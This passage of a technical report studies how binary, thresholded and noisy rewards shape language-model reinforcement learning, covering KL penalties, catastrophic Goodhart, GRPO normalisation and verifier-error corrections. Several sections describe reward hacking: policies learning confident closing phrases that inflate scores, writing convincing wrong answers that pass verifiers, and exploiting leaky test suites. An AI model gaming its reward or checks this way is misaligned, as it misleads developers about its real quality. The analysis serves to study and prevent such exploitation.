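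$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) + p\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\|\,\pi_0^+) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-\|\,\pi_0^-)$$

The first part compares the two pass rates. The second compares the policies' distributions over passing responses, $\pi^+$ and $\pi_0^+$, and the third does the same for failing responses. Raising the pass rate increases the first part of the penalty but also increases the reward. Changing the distribution within either class increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so the best policy leaves both distributions unchanged.

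*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers a common variation, the pass@k objective, which counts a prompt as solved if at least one of $k$ responses passes. The best policy has the same form, but with an effective $\beta$ for each prompt. Differentiating the objective shows that this value is $\beta / \big(k(1-p^*)^{k-1}\big)$, so the penalty is stronger for prompts with higher pass rates. The mix within each class still doesn't change.

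*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the objective depends only on the expected reward. Any policy that always passes is then optimal, even one that gives the same accepted answer every time. The penalty is therefore what preserves variety, and the binary reward helps only by not favouring some passing responses over others.

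### What happens to overrated answers

With a graded reward, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ keeps growing with the score, so a weaker penalty moves more probability towards the highest-scoring responses, whether or not those scores are accurate.

Suppose 80% of a policy's answers are poor and score 0, 19% are good and score 2, and 1% are poor but overrated and score 5. A threshold at 1 accepts the good and overrated answers. The formula gives the following best policies.

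| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Raw score: good | Raw score: overrated | Threshold: good | Threshold: overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 19% | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| 2 | 36% | 8% | 28% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 38% | 40% | 38% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 62% | 3% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 5% |

At $\beta = 2$, training on raw scores produces more good answers than training with the threshold, but as the penalty weakens, overrated answers come to dominate. With the threshold, they stay at their initial 5% of accepted answers. The threshold removes the advantage that overrated answers get from their higher scores, but it doesn't detect the error and still rewards them as much as good answers.

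*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a related result about two groups of responses. Every response in the first group has a reward of 1, while most in the second have a reward of 0 and a few have a very high one. If 5% of the second group have a reward of 5, its average is 0.25, and weak optimisation favours the first group. At $\beta = 1$, optimisation already favours the second group because of its rare high rewards. Comparing average rewards before training would not reveal this reversal.

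If the score of 5 in the table were accurate, training on raw scores would move the policy towards its best answers, while the threshold would keep those answers at 5% of accepted answers.

A policy can also learn a trick that raises the score of any answer, such as a confident closing phrase. The incentive to use it depends on how much it increases the reward compared with getting the answer right. In the earlier example, the mean score is 1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones.

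| Effect of the trick | Raw score | Threshold at zero, incorrect answer | Threshold at zero, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 to the score | 25% | 22% | 13% |
| Adds 5 to the score | 250% | 123% | 23% |

Each entry is the average gain from the trick as a percentage of the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers. A threshold at zero barely reduces the incentive for a small trick on incorrect answers, because many of those answers score just below zero. It cuts the value of a large trick by half or more, but adding 5 to the score of a wrong answer still raises the reward more than correcting it. Once a trick gets every answer over the threshold, all answers within each group receive the same reward and the updates stop, which prevents further exploitation of the score but also ends learning.

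### When the errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to responses that the reward model scores reliably. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail if a few responses have enormous errors. The paper writes the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of the response and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

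Their first theorem says that if scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof constructs one. The policy picks responses that score above some large $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, since a share $c/t$ of the responses now score more than $t$. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

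$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(U>t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed score, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks towards zero as $t$ increases.

For example, suppose one response in $t^3$ scores above $t$. Giving scores above 100 a total probability of 1% raises the average score by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of 0.08. Giving scores above 1,000 a total probability of 0.1% produces the same increase at a KL divergence of only 0.013. With normally distributed scores, the logarithm in the KL divergence grows like $t^2/2$, so getting the same increase from more extreme scores requires a larger KL divergence.

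Such a policy is almost identical to the starting policy, so its average quality hardly changes if quality itself has light tails. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's average quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

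A binary reward rules out the low-KL policies in the first theorem, because no response can earn more than 1. Raising the average reward by 0.3 means making an additional 30% of responses pass, which a policy can't do with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues say that any bounded reward prevents the problem, but the bound has to apply to each response. If a developer applies a bounded function only to the average score, the optimum moves back towards the starting policy and quality barely improves.

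The choice of threshold still matters. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy under a binary reward becomes the starting policy restricted to responses that pass. Kwa and colleagues analyse this kind of selection separately and find the same dependence on tails. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of passing responses falls back to the starting policy's average as the threshold rises.

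For example, suppose quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score equals quality for 99% of responses. For the other 1%, chosen at random, the score is quality plus 10.

| Threshold | Share of passing responses with the error | Average quality of passing responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1.43 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.64 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.01 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 slightly improves the accepted responses, but raising it further leaves almost nothing except errors. A strict threshold therefore protects poorly against rare, large errors.

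Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with Starling alone. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, and the ambiguous result for Starling on random sequences was compatible with light tails. They also searched for sequences that Starling overrates. A policy that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average score at a KL divergence of about 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. However, they could not search all possible sequences, and they expect the independence assumption to fail in practice. A threshold can help even without heavy tails, because the overrated answers in the earlier example caused harm with a score of only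 5.

Kwa and colleagues also warn that bounding a reward can discard real value. A trading agent's reward should reflect the size of its profits, and clipping it would remove the differences among the largest gains and losses. This loss does not arise when only an answer's correctness matters, because correctness has just two levels.

### Gradual limits

A developer can bound a reward without a sharp threshold. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), sets the reward to the Bradley–Terry probability that a response beats a reference response. The log-sigmoid-centred transformation from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues uses the logarithm of that probability. A threshold at the reference score would replace PAR's smooth curve with a step.

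They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which learns a baseline with a separate network. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark with those from before reinforcement learning. A score of 50% means no improvement.

| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
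| Log-sigmoid-centred transformation | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The clipped reward failed to prevent reward hacking here, although it has a bound at any given moment. This is probably because the bound follows the running mean, so it rises as the policy learns to raise its scores. Thresholds that follow the policy's own scores, such as the median of each group, may have the same weakness. A fixed ceiling did reduce reward hacking in a separate test. The log-sigmoid-centred transformation, which has no lower bound, also failed here.

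Fu and colleagues also tested a curve that resembles a strict threshold, $\sigma(3(s-3))$, where $s$ is the shaped score. It stays close to 0 until $s$ nears 3 and then rises steeply. Policies trained with it improved slowly at first, as one would expect when few responses pass the threshold. They later began to exploit the score, which shows that bounding the reward isn't enough to prevent reward hacking.

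A threshold at the reference score should do better on the first count. The reward for one response jumps from 0 to 1, but the average reward is the probability of passing, which changes smoothly as the policy improves. If scores are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, this probability is $\Phi(m-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal CDF. This S-shaped curve rises fastest when the mean is at the threshold, which is the case at the start of training if the developer sets $\tau$ near the score of a typical response from the starting policy. Fu and colleagues' results support centring in general. The uncentred reward $\sigma(r)$ did much worse than PAR, even when PAR used a single reference response.

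The PAR results also suggest where score differences are informative. The Bradley–Terry probability tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 above the reference. Beyond that point, higher scores were much less informative about quality. Optimisation was also relatively safe when scores were low. A threshold at the reference discards differences in both the informative and the unreliable range, whereas PAR mainly flattens the unreliable range.

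The benefit may not fully carry over to GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute much of it to easier training of the separate baseline network, which learns poorly from very large rewards, and GRPO has no such network. In their GRPO runs with Llama 3.1 8B, PAR ended with a win rate of about 62%, against 52% for raw scores, but both win rates had declined during training. With Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. All of these experiments used dialogue, so they don't test tasks where answers are right or wrong.

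### Near-ties

A threshold can also suppress the small score differences that GRPO amplifies when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a standard deviation of 1.118 and get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 get the same advantages, because their distances from the mean and their standard deviation are both one hundred times smaller. In general, replacing every score $s$ in a group by $a + bs$ with positive $b$ leaves the advantages unchanged.

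A threshold at zero gives all four near-tied responses a reward of 1, so the group produces no update. This protection requires all the near-tied scores to fall on the same side of the threshold. A threshold at 2.015 would split the same group in half and assign advantages of −1 and +1 for a difference of 0.01. Dr. GRPO avoids this amplification without a threshold.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this amplification in image generation and called it illusory advantage. They trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with several reward models that often gave nearly equal scores to images for the same prompt. With HPSv2, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The earlier collapse with HPSv2 is consistent with amplification, because its scores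 varied less within each group.

The paper's remedy replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of other images in the group that it beats. One comparison keeps the reward model fixed and changes only how training uses the scores. The paper reports results on UniGenBench, its own benchmark of how well images match prompts.

| Training | UniGenBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.30 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
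| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from a model trained to compare images (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 |

Converting the scores into win rates accounts for 0.70 points of the 5.84-point gain over training on scores, and most of the rest comes with the different reward model. The conversion also greatly reduced the drift towards dark images.

This is only indirect evidence that near-ties caused the problem, because win rates don't remove the amplification. The scores 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 become win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and dividing by their standard deviation yields the same four advantages as before. Win rates may instead have helped by limiting outliers. In a group of eight, the size the researchers used, a single high outlier can get an advantage of up to 2.65 with raw scores, but at most 1.53 with win rates if there are no ties. A more direct test would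 be to keep the raw scores but not divide by the standard deviation.

### When the discarded differences are errors

A threshold helps if the score differences within each class are errors, as with overrated answers and near-ties. It does harm if those differences reflect quality, as with partially correct solutions.

Right-or-wrong tasks seem ideal for a threshold, since two correct answers cannot differ in correctness. Cohen mentions this type of exception, where splitting a variable can increase a correlation because the underlying relationship is a step. How much thresholding helps depends on how well the scores separate correct and incorrect answers. Suppose half of the answers are correct and the scores in each class are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The table gives the squared correlation between correctness and each of three possible rewards.

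| Mean score of correct and incorrect answers | Raw score | Threshold at zero | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| +1 and −1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| +2 and −2 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Thresholding removes mostly noise when the classes are well separated, but when they overlap it discards the score's distance from zero, which indicates how likely an answer is to be correct. The two rewards perform equally well when the means are about 1.2 from zero. The calibrated probability is at least as good as either in every row, which agrees with Cohen's view that it is better to model a curved relationship than to split the variable. These figures, like the earlier comparison of squared errors, don't account for what a policy might learn to exploit during training.

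To test whether a reward model's score differences within a class reflect quality, a developer can collect pairs of responses from that class and ask graders who can't see the scores which response is better. If the higher-scoring one wins only about half the time, the differences can be treated as errors. The oversensitivity that Viswanathan and colleagues measured in popular reward models is an error of this kind. The result may differ between the two classes. If differences among low scores reflect quality but those among high scores don't, the developer can cap the reward at $\min(s, \tau)$, which keeps the order of poor responses and removes the incentive to push scores beyond $\tau$.

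## Theory: a thresholded score as a yes/no signal with errors

A reward model's score can be off by any amount. Thresholding removes the errors that leave the score on the correct side of the threshold and turns the rest into wrong labels.

Suppose an ideal score would be positive for every correct answer and negative for every incorrect one, and the actual score is the ideal score plus an error. A correct answer with an ideal score of 1.5 and an error of −1 scores 0.5, so it still earns 1 and the error has no effect. A correct answer with an ideal score of 0.4 and an error of −0.5 scores −0.1, so this smaller error changes the reward from 1 to 0, the largest error possible in a binary reward.

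Thresholding mislabels answers near the threshold most often. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, it mislabels 40% of answers whose ideal score is 0.25 away from zero, 16% of those 1 away, and 2% of those 2 away. The usual theory of noisy binary rewards describes the verifier by two error rates and does not account for these differences.

### Expected rewards and updates

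El Mansouri and colleagues use the same basic model as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Each response has a hidden label $c$, which is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward $R$ is this label with random errors, which have false-positive rate $a$ and false-negative rate $b$. The probability of an error depends only on whether the response is correct.

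An incorrect response earns $a$ on average. A correct one earns $1-b$, which equals $a + J$ because $J = 1-a-b$. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid c] = a + Jc$$

A policy that answers correctly with probability $p$ therefore has an average reward of $\mu = a + Jp$. Dr. GRPO subtracts the average, so the expected advantage of a response is

$$(a + Jc) - (a + Jp) = J(c-p)$$

A perfect verifier would give $c-p$. Since the flips are unrelated to the content of the response, the whole expected gradient shrinks by the factor $J$ and keeps its direction. With $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.3$ and a policy that is right 40% of the time, correct answers get an average advantage of +0.3 instead of +0.6, and incorrect ones get −0.2 instead of −0.4. (Using the mean of a finite group of $G$ responses adds a factor of $1-1/G$, with or without flips.)

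GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, which is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ instead of the $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ of the true labels. Its gradient shrinks by

$$J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

For $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, this gives the following fractions of the clean update.

| Share of responses correct | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
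| 95% | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Flips make the rewards vary more, which increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. This reduces the extra weight GRPO gives to very hard and very easy prompts, which Liu and colleagues criticised.

### Where training settles

The smaller gradient need not change the result of training unless there is a KL penalty, which flips do not weaken. With the penalty, the developer maximises $a + Jp$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/\beta}$ instead of $e^{1/\beta}$. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, a perfect verifier raised the success rate from 20% to 65%. With $J = 0.5$, the best policy reaches only 40%, and longer training cannot improve on it.

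GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the effective reward depend on the current success rate. El Mansouri and colleagues describe training as a series of rounds, each of which optimises the penalised objective fully. Leaving out a small stabilising constant, the success rate after a round is

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}\right)$$

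where $p_0$ is the starting policy's success rate and $\mu$ comes from the success rate before the round. For a perfect verifier, $J = 1$ and $\mu = p$. Starting at 20% with $\beta = 1$, the success rate settles at 68% with a perfect verifier and at 41% with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$. The researchers prove that flips lower the result of a round at every success rate and conclude that training settles at a lower accuracy, although one still above the starting policy's.

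### Correcting the reward

If the developer knows both error rates, simple algebra removes the bias. Solving $\mathbb{E}[R \mid c] = a + Jc$ for $c$ suggests the corrected reward

$$\hat R = \frac{R-a}{J}$$

which both papers adapt from work on supervised learning with noisy labels. Cai and colleagues call it the backward correction. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, an acceptance counts as $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ and a rejection as $-0.2/0.5 = -0.4$. The averages come out as they should:

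- A correct answer passes 70% of the time and averages $0.7 \times 1.6 - 0.3 \times 0.4 = 1$.
- An incorrect answer passes 20% of the time and averages $0.2 \times 1.6 - 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0$.

Individual rewards are still wrong as often as before, and their two possible values are now further apart. The problem grows as $J$ falls. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.5$, an acceptance counts as 6 and a rejection as −4, so detecting the difference of 1 in average reward between correct and incorrect answers takes many responses.

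In GRPO, the correction has no effect by itself, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards in a group, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both changes. Corrected rewards of 1.6, 1.6, −0.4 and −0.4 give the same advantages as uncorrected rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the divisor as well. The variance of the corrected rewards combines the variance of the true labels with additional variance from the flips, and their estimate subtracts the second part:

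$$Z = V - \frac{\bar c\, b(1-b) + (1-\bar c)\,a(1-a)}{J^2}$$

Here $V$ is the sample variance of the corrected rewards in the group, and $\bar c$ is their mean, which estimates the share of correct answers. If 40% of answers are correct, $V$ is 0.96 on average. The flips account for 0.72 of this, and the remaining 0.24 is the variance of the true labels, $0.4 \times 0.6$. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.24}$ instead of $\sqrt{0.96}$ doubles the advantages and restores the size of the clean update. It also restores the extra weight GRPO puts on very hard and very easy prompts, which a developer may not want.

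The estimate is unreliable in small groups. If one of eight responses passes, $Z$ is −0.11, but a variance cannot be negative. If three pass, $Z$ is 0.36, although the variance of a yes/no label cannot exceed 0.25. The algorithm replaces negative estimates with a small positive constant and divides by its square root, which can produce very large advantages.

### A correction that needs only the false-negative rate

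Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which avoids dividing by $J$. It multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by $b$ if the response passes and by $b-1$ if it fails. With $b = 0.3$, the weights are +0.3 and −0.7. A correct answer has an average weight of $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$. An incorrect answer, with $a = 0.2$, has an average weight of $0.2 \times 0.3 - 0.8 \times 0.7 = -0.5$, which is $-J$. Training lowers the probability of incorrect answers, and correct answers gain that probability. The expected update again points in the same direction as the update from clean rewards and is $J$ times as large.

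The method works without $a$ because the weight is $R - (1-b)$, the observed reward minus a constant baseline. Even a wrong value of $b$ would not change the expected direction, because it only shifts that constant. The baseline $1-b$ is the average reward of a policy that always answers correctly, so the method compares each response with that policy instead of with its group.

The choice of baseline changes individual updates. When all eight responses in a group fail, GRPO makes no update, while the forward correction gives each response a weight of −0.7. Subtracting the group's mean would remove this difference and bring back the ordinary noisy update, so the researchers skip that step.

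They estimate $b$ during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second verifier, a small language model. If that model overturns one in four of the sampled rejections, they assume that a quarter of all rejections are false negatives. To calculate $b$ from this, they treat every accepted answer as correct. That is reasonable for a strict rule-based checker, but a thresholded reward model also has false positives. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, the reward model accepts 35 correct and 10 incorrect answers and rejects 15 correct ones. Even with a perfect second verifier, the estimate of $b$ is $15/(15+45) = 25\%$ instead of 30%.

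### What one pair of rates can change

Developers will usually measure one value of $a$ and one of $b$ for the whole dataset, as El Mansouri and colleagues do in their experiments. Under Dr. GRPO, the corrected advantage is then

$$\frac{R_i-a}{J} - \frac{\bar R - a}{J} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{J}$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward. The false-positive rate cancels, and the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, $1/J$. It cannot tell a wrong label from a right one.

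With $J = 0.5$, doubling all advantages has exactly the same effect on the gradient as keeping the noisy rewards, halving the KL weight $\beta$ and doubling the learning rate. The change in the learning rate may matter little, since popular optimisers such as Adam rescale updates by the recent size of the gradient. The change relative to the KL penalty still matters, and it explains how the correction can raise the final success rate in the earlier example from 40% back to 65%. However, a developer could get the same result by lowering $\beta$, without measuring any error rates. A fair test should therefore compare the correction with a run on uncorrected rewards in which $\beta$ and the learning rate have been tuned. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the method from Cai and colleagues, calling it "effectively a change in learning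 rate".

This simplicity also limits the damage from bad estimates. If the developer uses $\hat J$ instead of the true $J$, the update is $J/\hat J$ times the clean one. A bound from El Mansouri and colleagues implies that about 3,500 labelled responses of each class are enough to estimate a $J$ of 0.5 to within 10%, with 95% confidence. For a $J$ of 0.1, about 88,000 of each class are enough.

Reward models rarely have the same error rates on every prompt, because the zero point of a preference score can differ between prompts. Suppose $J$ is 0.8 on half of the prompts and 0.2 on the other half. Dividing the update by the average $J$ of 0.5 gives the first half 1.6 times the clean update and the second half 0.4 times, so the first half still gets four times as much weight as the second. Estimating the error rates separately for each prompt would correct this imbalance, but it would require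 labelled answers to each prompt, which the developer was hoping to avoid.

### The sign of $J$

Without a KL penalty, theory gives a more optimistic picture. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat the possible responses to a prompt as a small number of solution methods, each either correct or incorrect, and follow their probabilities through many small GRPO updates. With one method of each kind, the success rate changes as

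$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. If $J$ is positive, the success rate climbs towards 100%. If $J$ is negative, it falls towards zero, and at $J = 0$ it only drifts. The researchers call the change at zero a phase transition and sum up the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow learning without changing where it ends. A policy that never produces a correct answer is an exception, because it has nothing to reinforce.

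GRPO can learn at different speeds from two verifiers with the same $J$. According to the formula, with $J = 0.3$ and a success rate of 10%, it learns 2.6 times as fast when all the errors are false negatives as when they are all false positives. At a success rate of 90%, it learns faster with false positives. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which false positives raise a lot when correct answers are rare, as do false negatives when correct answers are common.

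The "rate, not fate" result seems to contradict the lower accuracy that El Mansouri and colleagues derive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, attributes the difference to the KL penalty. When Rad and colleagues add a penalty to their equation, the success rate also settles at an intermediate value that depends on $J$.

For a thresholded score, $J$ is positive as long as correct answers pass more often than incorrect ones. A misplaced zero lowers $J$, but only bad ranking can make it negative. The equation applies to each prompt separately, and on a question with a popular misconception, a reward model may score the misconception above the correct answer. If this makes $J$ negative for that question, training makes the policy worse on it, even if the average $J$ is well above zero.

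### Errors that repeat

Everything so far relies on flips being random. But a reward model normally scores a finished response deterministically, so the same response gets the same score and the same binary reward every time.

Repeated scoring can reduce independent random errors, but not the errors of a deterministic reward model. With independent random flips at $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, a developer could score each response nine times and take the majority verdict. This would lower the false-positive rate to 2% and the false-negative rate to 10%, raising $J$ from 0.5 to 0.88. A deterministic reward model gives the same verdict all nine times, so $J$ stays at 0.5. Unit tests for code have the same property. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies test suites that accept wrong programs because of persistent gaps in particular tasks.

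Egashira and colleagues call an error systematic if it depends on the prompt and the response, and random if it depends only on whether the response is correct. Random errors keep $a$ and $b$ constant during training. With systematic errors, both rates can change as the policy's responses change, and the policy can learn to change them. The average reward is still $p(1-b) + (1-p)a$, but its gradient now has three parts:

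$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[R] = J\,\nabla p + (1-p)\,\nabla a - p\,\nabla b$$

The first part is the clean gradient, shrunk as in the random model. The second part rewards the policy for making its wrong answers pass more often, and the third rewards it for making its correct answers fail less often. Cai and colleagues derive the same bias as a covariance between the verifier's errors and the policy's gradient among responses of equal correctness.

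The last two parts have different consequences. A policy that reduces $b$ learns to present correct answers in a form that passes, which takes some training time but does not reward wrong answers. This is impossible on prompts where every correct answer fails. A policy that increases $a$ learns to write more convincing wrong answers. The factor $1-p$ makes this incentive strongest on hard prompts, where most answers are wrong.

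### How a positive $J$ can mislead

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and all of these answers pass. Another 20% of its answers are wrong but end with a confident phrase that lifts their score above the threshold. The remaining 40% are wrong and fail. A third of the wrong answers pass, so $a = 1/3$, $b = 0$ and $J = 0.67$.

The same wrong answers pass the threshold every time. Like the overrated answers in the earlier example, they keep their share of the accepted answers, here one third, so a policy trained with a very weak KL penalty reaches only 67% accuracy. By then, every wrong answer the policy still gives passes, so $a$ has risen to 1, $J$ has fallen to 0 and learning stops. If the false positives were random, accuracy would approach 100%.

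The result can be worse without the penalty. In the model from Rad and colleagues, GRPO also makes the most common correct method replace the other correct ones. If the verifier's verdict on each method is fixed, the same analysis applies to every method it accepts, including wrong ones. Suppose the 40% of answers that are correct divide evenly among four methods, while all the answers with the confident phrase count as one method. The wrong method starts at 20%, against 10% for each correct one, so it replaces them and accuracy falls from 40% to zero. A real language model may do better, since learning one correct method can help it with the others. According to Gupta and Joshi, the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory for errors that a policy can exploit.

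The initial $J$ is the same in both versions, so it can't be used to predict how training will go. The outcome depends more on which responses contain the error and how often the policy writes them. Egashira and colleagues measure the first factor with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect verifier would give to responses with a feature that triggers false positives, such as a particular phrase. A negative value means that responses with the feature are worse than the policy's average. In their arithmetic experiments, common features with negative values tended to lead to collapse and common features with positive values to a plateau, while rare harmful features tended to die out.

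Errors can also repeat without being learnable. In one test, Cai and colleagues decided each flip by hashing the prompt's data source, its reference answer and the response, so an identical response always received the same verdict. Changing a single character in the response gives an unrelated verdict, so these errors are almost random noise for a policy that rarely writes the same long answer twice. The false-negative rate also depended on the answer's format, which a policy could learn, but the false-positive rate was the same for all formats. The corrections helped under these conditions, but this is little evidence that they would help when a reward model overrates a whole class of wrong answers.

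In that case the correction may even do harm. Dividing by $J$ enlarges all three parts of the gradient, including the incentive to raise $a$. It also weakens the relative effect of the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the responses on which the developer measured the error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no study that tested either correction against false positives that a policy can exploit.

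A developer can check whether the random-error model is a reasonable approximation by labelling some of the policy's own responses at several points in training. If errors are random, the estimates of $a$ and $b$ should differ only by sampling noise. A rise in $a$ suggests that the policy is learning to write answers that the reward model overrates. The developer can get an earlier warning by checking whether superficial features of wrong answers, such as length, format or opening words, predict which ones pass, because a policy can easily learn to produce these features.

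## Experiments: training on yes/no rewards with measured error rates

The simplest way to test the theory of random flips is to flip correct verdicts at chosen rates. El Mansouri and colleagues began with this, then trained on the thresholded scores of real reward models, whose errors may not be random.

### Random flips at known rates

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, with Dr. GRPO on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. Training ran for ten passes through the data, with five sampled responses per problem. A program compared each final answer with the reference answer, and they flipped the results at random. The table gives accuracy on the 1,319 test problems, which they graded without flips.

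| False-positive and false-negative rates | $J$ | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 1 | 74.33% | – | 65.69% | – |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.11% | 71.78% | 60.11% | 70.55% |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.40% | 71.17% | 59.84% | 71.04% |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.92% | 70.58% | 52.99% | 68.51% |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.21% | 68.31% | 50.18% | 54.66% |
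| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.38% | 56.34% | 34.98% | 38.53% |

Without correction, accuracy falls steadily as $J$ falls, as the theory predicts. The losses in the table probably reflect slow and noisy learning within ten passes. The researchers instead emphasise that training settles at a lower success rate when $J$ is lower, but that effect depends on the KL penalty, whose weight $\beta$ was only 0.01 in these runs. By the earlier formula for Dr. GRPO, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. Even at $J = 0.1$ this is about 22,000, enough to raise a success rate of 20% to 99.98%.

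The researchers repeated the test with larger models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

| Policy | No flips | 0.1 and 0.2, uncorrected | 0.1 and 0.2, corrected | 0.3 and 0.4, uncorrected | 0.3 and 0.4, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.93% | 39.70% | 43.32% | 34.24% | 39.13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.76% | 51.01% | 51.70% | 52.56% | 53.02% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.24% | 39.49% | 45.16% | 24.87% | 31.58% |

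For the two Qwen models, the correction recovered between a quarter and just under half of the lost accuracy. It restores the average update but leaves each label as likely to be wrong as before, so a full recovery would have been surprising. The flips barely affected Llama-3.2-3B, which did slightly better with more of them.

### Why did the correction help?

Under Dr. GRPO, correcting the reward with one pair of error rates only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. In the mildest setting, this multiplier is 1.25. Qwen3-0.6B gained 0.7 percentage points from the correction, and Llama-3.2-1B gained 10.4. The optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels constant factors in the gradient, and the researchers also capped the gradient's size. Llama's gain is therefore hard to explain unless its training was unstable or much of its gain was due to chance.

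El Mansouri and colleagues show that correcting the reward in GRPO without changing the divisor has no effect. They still trained three models with this correction alongside uncorrected ones, all starting from Qwen3-0.6B, so their experiments unintentionally measure how much results vary by chance.

| Source of the binary reward | Uncorrected GRPO | Corrected reward, usual divisor | Corrected reward and divisor |
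|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips (0.2 and 0.1) | 75.73% | 75.44% | 77.88% |
| 8B outcome reward model | 76.47% | 72.82% | 79.12% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37% | 73.13% | 75.18% |

The first two columns should agree apart from chance and small numerical details, but in the second row they differ by 3.65 points. Based on the researchers' own algebra, this drop probably shows how much two equivalent runs can differ, though they read it as evidence that correcting the reward alone does harm. They used one fixed random seed and report no repeated runs, so the tables have no error bars. Each accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the size of the test set alone.

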